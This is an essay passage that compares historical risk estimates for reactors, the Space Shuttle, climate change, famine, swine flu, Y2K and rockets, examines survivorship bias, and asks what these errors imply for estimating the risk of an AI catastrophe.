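Nuclear engineers estimate the risk of a damaged reactor core by listing the combinations of failures that could cause it and calculating how likely each one is. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) describes an early example from 1966. General Electric reasoned that three major subsystems would each fail once in a hundred years, so the probability of all three failing together was one in a million per year.

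This multiplication is correct only if the failures are independent. The Fukushima plant in Japan had 13 backup generators, and a single tsunami disabled 12 of them in 2011. If each generator had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of exactly 12 failing that year would be about one in 100 billion.

In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study, the first full assessment of this kind, put the risk of a core melting at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). The worldwide accident record, which includes some accidents from before 1975, suggests a higher figure, but how much higher depends on which list of accidents is used. The last row of the table uses the longest list cited in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

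| Count | Accidents | Rate per reactor-year | Multiple of the 1975 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin and colleagues: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | 3 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 |
| Raju, counting Fukushima once | 6 | 1 in 2,541 | 8 |
| Raju, counting three reactors at Fukushima | 8 | 1 in 1,906 | 10 |
| Longest list, including early and experimental reactors | 11 | 1 in 1,309 | 15 |

Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, so counting all three makes sense for a rate per reactor. But one tsunami caused all three accidents, and treating them as independent would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

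Siu and colleagues object to pooling the world's reactors because designs and sites differ and operators have made many improvements after accidents. American reactors had one core accident, at Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. Recent calculations for American plants average about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the same as the 1975 figure. If that had been the true risk throughout, there would have been a 17% chance of at least one accident, so the American record alone can't show that the calculations are too low. At the same risk, the chance of three or more accidents worldwide would be only about 4%, which is fairly strong evidence of an underestimate, though the 1975 study was about American reactors and Chernobyl had a very different design.

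Manufacturers claim much lower risks for newer designs, from about 1 in 1.4 million to 1 in 10 million. Raju calculates that the accident record virtually rules out such figures, but he assumes that experience has made reactors at most 50 times safer. Dividing his observed rate by 50 gives about 1 in 95,000, which is still about 15 times the highest risk the manufacturers claim, so his conclusion depends heavily on that assumption. We can't tell from accidents at old reactors how safe a new design is. The chance of a mistake in the analysis is a better reason to doubt a claim of 1 in 10 million.

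The nuclear calculations also contained pessimistic errors. Siu and colleagues note that early analysts used expert judgment to estimate how often events that can start an accident would happen, and that later statistics showed these estimates were too high. Experts can thus overestimate the dangers they consider and still underestimate the total risk because they leave others out.

### Climate scientists and drama

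Critics often accuse climate scientists of alarmism, as they do people who warn about AI. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) reviews comparisons of observed changes with predictions by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. In 2001 the IPCC predicted that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimeters a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimeters a year from 1993 to 2006. Arctic summer ice shrank faster than the models had predicted, while temperatures mostly matched forecasts. Brysse and colleagues conclude that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They suggest that scientists value restraint, so they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one.

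False alarms can also harm those who raise them. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that a major ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf, and a spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". The warning was not necessarily exaggerated, since the scientists had said only that a hole could form, and one comparable to some Antarctic holes did form in 2011.

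*Science is the Shortcut* (2013), a critical blog post, counts 11 predictions in the paper, of which five were accurate, five too low and one too high. This is weak evidence of bias, because if wrong predictions were equally likely to be too high or too low, at least five of six would be too low about 11% of the time. Several of the predictions are also successive forecasts of the same sea level, so they are not independent. The post lists findings that the IPCC overstated, such as the melting of Himalayan glaciers, and quotes former IPCC chair Robert Watson, who said that the mistakes found in the IPCC's 2007 report all seemed to make climate change look more serious.

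Both sides could be right, because Brysse and colleagues concentrated on physical changes such as sea level, while Watson was talking about the consequences of climate change. Scientists might understate the physical changes and overstate their consequences.

### Famine and swine flu

Some famous predictions of disaster were far too high. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed several million people in that decade, roughly a hundredth of his figure. Farmers increased their harvests much faster than Ehrlich had expected, partly by planting new varieties of wheat and rice. Ehrlich could not claim that his warning had prevented the famines, because he had written that they would happen "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". The error counts heavily against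 him because he had also presented mass starvation as certain.

Government officials have made similar mistakes. In early 1976 a new swine flu infected about 230 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one. David Mathews, the US secretary of health, education and welfare, wrote that projections showed the virus would kill a million Americans that year. The 1918 flu would have killed roughly that many in the larger population of 1976. The virus never caused an epidemic outside the base. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people, but only from October, months after the outbreak had died out, so vaccination can't explain why the epidemic never came.

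Mathews treated a possible disaster as the expected one. If a repeat of 1918 would have killed a million people but had only a 2% chance of happening, the expected number of deaths was 20,000. Preparing a vaccine could still have been sensible at those odds.

### Warnings that may have prevented a disaster

A high estimate of risk can start out right and become wrong because people act on it. According to Jones, a NASA analysis put the Apollo moon program's chance of success at "less than 5 percent". Another estimate was that 30 astronauts would die before three returned safely. NASA then landed astronauts on the moon in six of seven attempts, and no astronauts died in space.

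The estimates were clearly too pessimistic about the missions NASA flew, but perhaps not about the missions it would have flown had it worried less. Three astronauts died in a fire during a launch-pad test in 1967. Jones credits Apollo's later success to the intense concern with safety after the fire and to an awareness of the risk from the start. However, NASA's administrator feared that the numbers "could do irreparable harm" and ended this kind of analysis. Jones argues that, as a result, the Shuttle's designers accepted dangers that nobody had measured.

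In September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention projected up to 1.4 million Ebola cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by the following January if nobody took further measures and people did not change their behavior. The whole West African epidemic ended with about 28,600 reported cases. But governments sent help and people changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead, so the projection's conditions were not met and nobody can check whether it was right.

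People still argue about the year 2000 problem. Many programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so computers could mistake 2000 for 1900. Edward Yardeni, an economist at Deutsche Bank, put the chance that this would cause a severe global recession at 70%. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and only scattered failures occurred on January 1, 2000.

Defenders of the repairs point out that programmers found and fixed many real faults, and that some of those they missed did harm. In England, a faulty program gave more than 150 pregnant women the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Sceptics answer that countries such as Italy, and many small businesses, did much less and had few serious problems. This is good evidence that some of the spending was unnecessary, but not that all of it was. Countries and businesses that did little often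 relied less on old custom-written software, and they benefited when suppliers corrected the programs they sold to everyone.

Yardeni's forecast is easier to assess than the general warnings because he made it while the repairs were under way and had to allow for them. If he overestimated the danger, the success of the repairs doesn't excuse the error. Still, one miss is only modest evidence that 70% was too high.

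### Whether the forecaster's position predicts the error

The theory that people underestimate the risks of dangerous projects they run and exaggerate dangers they campaign against fits only some of these cases. It fits NASA's managers and Ehrlich. But Mathews and the Apollo analysts worked for the government, and their estimates were too high. Critics often treat climate scientists as campaigners, yet the predictions that Brysse and colleagues examined were more often too low than too high.

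Feynman provided a better test by reporting how likely people in four positions thought the Shuttle's main engines were to cause a mission to fail.

| Source of the estimate | Estimated risk per mission |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA engineers at the Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

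The further estimators were from the people selling or defending the Shuttle, the higher their estimates, as the theory predicts. But the most independent estimate was not clearly the most accurate. The main engines caused neither accident. If they had a 1 in 100 risk of causing a loss on each flight, there was only about a 26% chance of 135 flights without one, and at 2 in 100 the chance was about 7%. NASA also improved the engines over the years, so the outsider may have been right about the early ones. We can't tell from these flights which of the three lower estimates was closest.

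Collections of famous cases can also make perfectly calibrated estimates look biased. Suppose the operators of 1,000 plants each correctly estimate a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster. On average, one plant will have a disaster, and investigators will cite its operator as an example of complacency. Nobody will write a report about the other 999, so operators will look too optimistic. Campaigners who correctly give each of ten dangers a 10% chance will look too pessimistic, because about nine of the dangers will never happen and critics can cite all nine as false alarms.

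To avoid this, researchers would have to collect every estimate of a certain kind before knowing the outcomes. Studies of rockets come closer to this than lists of famous disasters. Cross and Vesely conclude in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that new rockets have failed significantly more often on their early flights than risk assessments predicted. One reason is that the assessments usually describe a mature rocket, after test flights have exposed its worst faults.

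Benjamin and colleagues estimate how much of rockets' early risk came from dangers that engineers had missed or underrated. For the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, the total initial risk was about ten times the risk from known causes, and for the American Atlas about three times. For Delta, which engineers developed from an existing rocket, there was almost no difference. This suggests that designers' calculations are most likely to be too low when the technology is new. These comparisons are better evidence than the famous Shuttle case, but they apply to calculations from lists of known faults, and people who estimate the risk from AI by overall judgment may already have allowed for dangers they can't name.

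### Disasters that leave no witnesses

*Anthropic Shadow* (2010), by Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, argues that the record of past disasters can also mislead because only survivors can read it. Nobody can find evidence that humanity's ancestors died out, however likely that once was. For the same reason, the record can understate how often disasters happened that would probably, but not certainly, have killed them.

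Let *P* be the probability that a catastrophe struck during some past period, and *Q* the probability that our ancestors would have survived it. Among the possible histories that lead to people living today, the share that contain the catastrophe is

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

If a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening (*P*) and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it (*Q*), the catastrophe would appear in 0.05/0.55, or about 9%, of the histories that have survivors. Someone who took 9% for the true probability would underestimate the risk more than fivefold. As *Q* approaches zero, so does this share, and a catastrophe that always killed everyone would never appear in survivors' history, however common it was. This bias could matter for giant asteroids and supervolcanoes, but it hardly matters for smaller disasters. Astronomers can partly avoid it by counting craters on the Moon, where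 an impact would not have killed our ancestors.

Critics, including the philosopher Teruji Thomas, deny that the record needs any such correction. The main objection is that our survival is evidence of low risk. Suppose someone finds no trace of a past catastrophe and wants to know whether its probability was 50% or 1%. A clean record was 50% likely in the first case and 99% likely in the second, which favors the lower risk by about two to one. If *Q*, the chance of surviving the catastrophe, is 10% and the person takes survival for granted, the chances of a clean record become 91% and 99.9%, which favor the lower risk by only 1.1 to one. But the person has learned both that our ancestors survived and that the record is clean. The chances of both together are 50% and 99%, so the two-to-one conclusion stands. The dispute is about whether people should count their own existence as evidence,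 and philosophers have not settled it.

Neither answer would change estimates of the risk from AI much. Capable AI systems have existed for only a few years, and hardly anyone thinks they were likely to have killed everyone by now. If the chance was one in a thousand, people would have survived in 99.9% of possible histories, so extinction could have removed very little evidence. For the same reason, having survived AI so far is almost no evidence that future AI will be safe. Humanity's survival over the past 300,000 years is evidence about the risk from asteroids and volcanoes, but it is little evidence about a technology that didn't exist for nearly all of that time.

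### Applying the errors to AI

A forecaster who wanted to correct an estimate of AI risk using these cases would have to choose which case to use. An estimate of 3% becomes 15% when multiplied by five, the factor by which a detailed analysis would have understated the Shuttle's risk before Challenger. It becomes 0.03% when divided by 100, roughly the size of Ehrlich's error. Multiplying by ten, the factor from the Soviet rockets, would turn an estimate of 15% into an impossible 150%.

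Estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe means judging complicated new machines whose dangers are not fully known, as engineers did with the Shuttle and reactors. It also means predicting how whole societies would respond to a threat, as forecasters of famine and flu did. Nobody has a sample of comparable technologies from which to calculate how much weight to give each set of cases. The cases show that experts can be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more in either direction, but they don't provide a base rate precise enough to correct an estimate of 3%.
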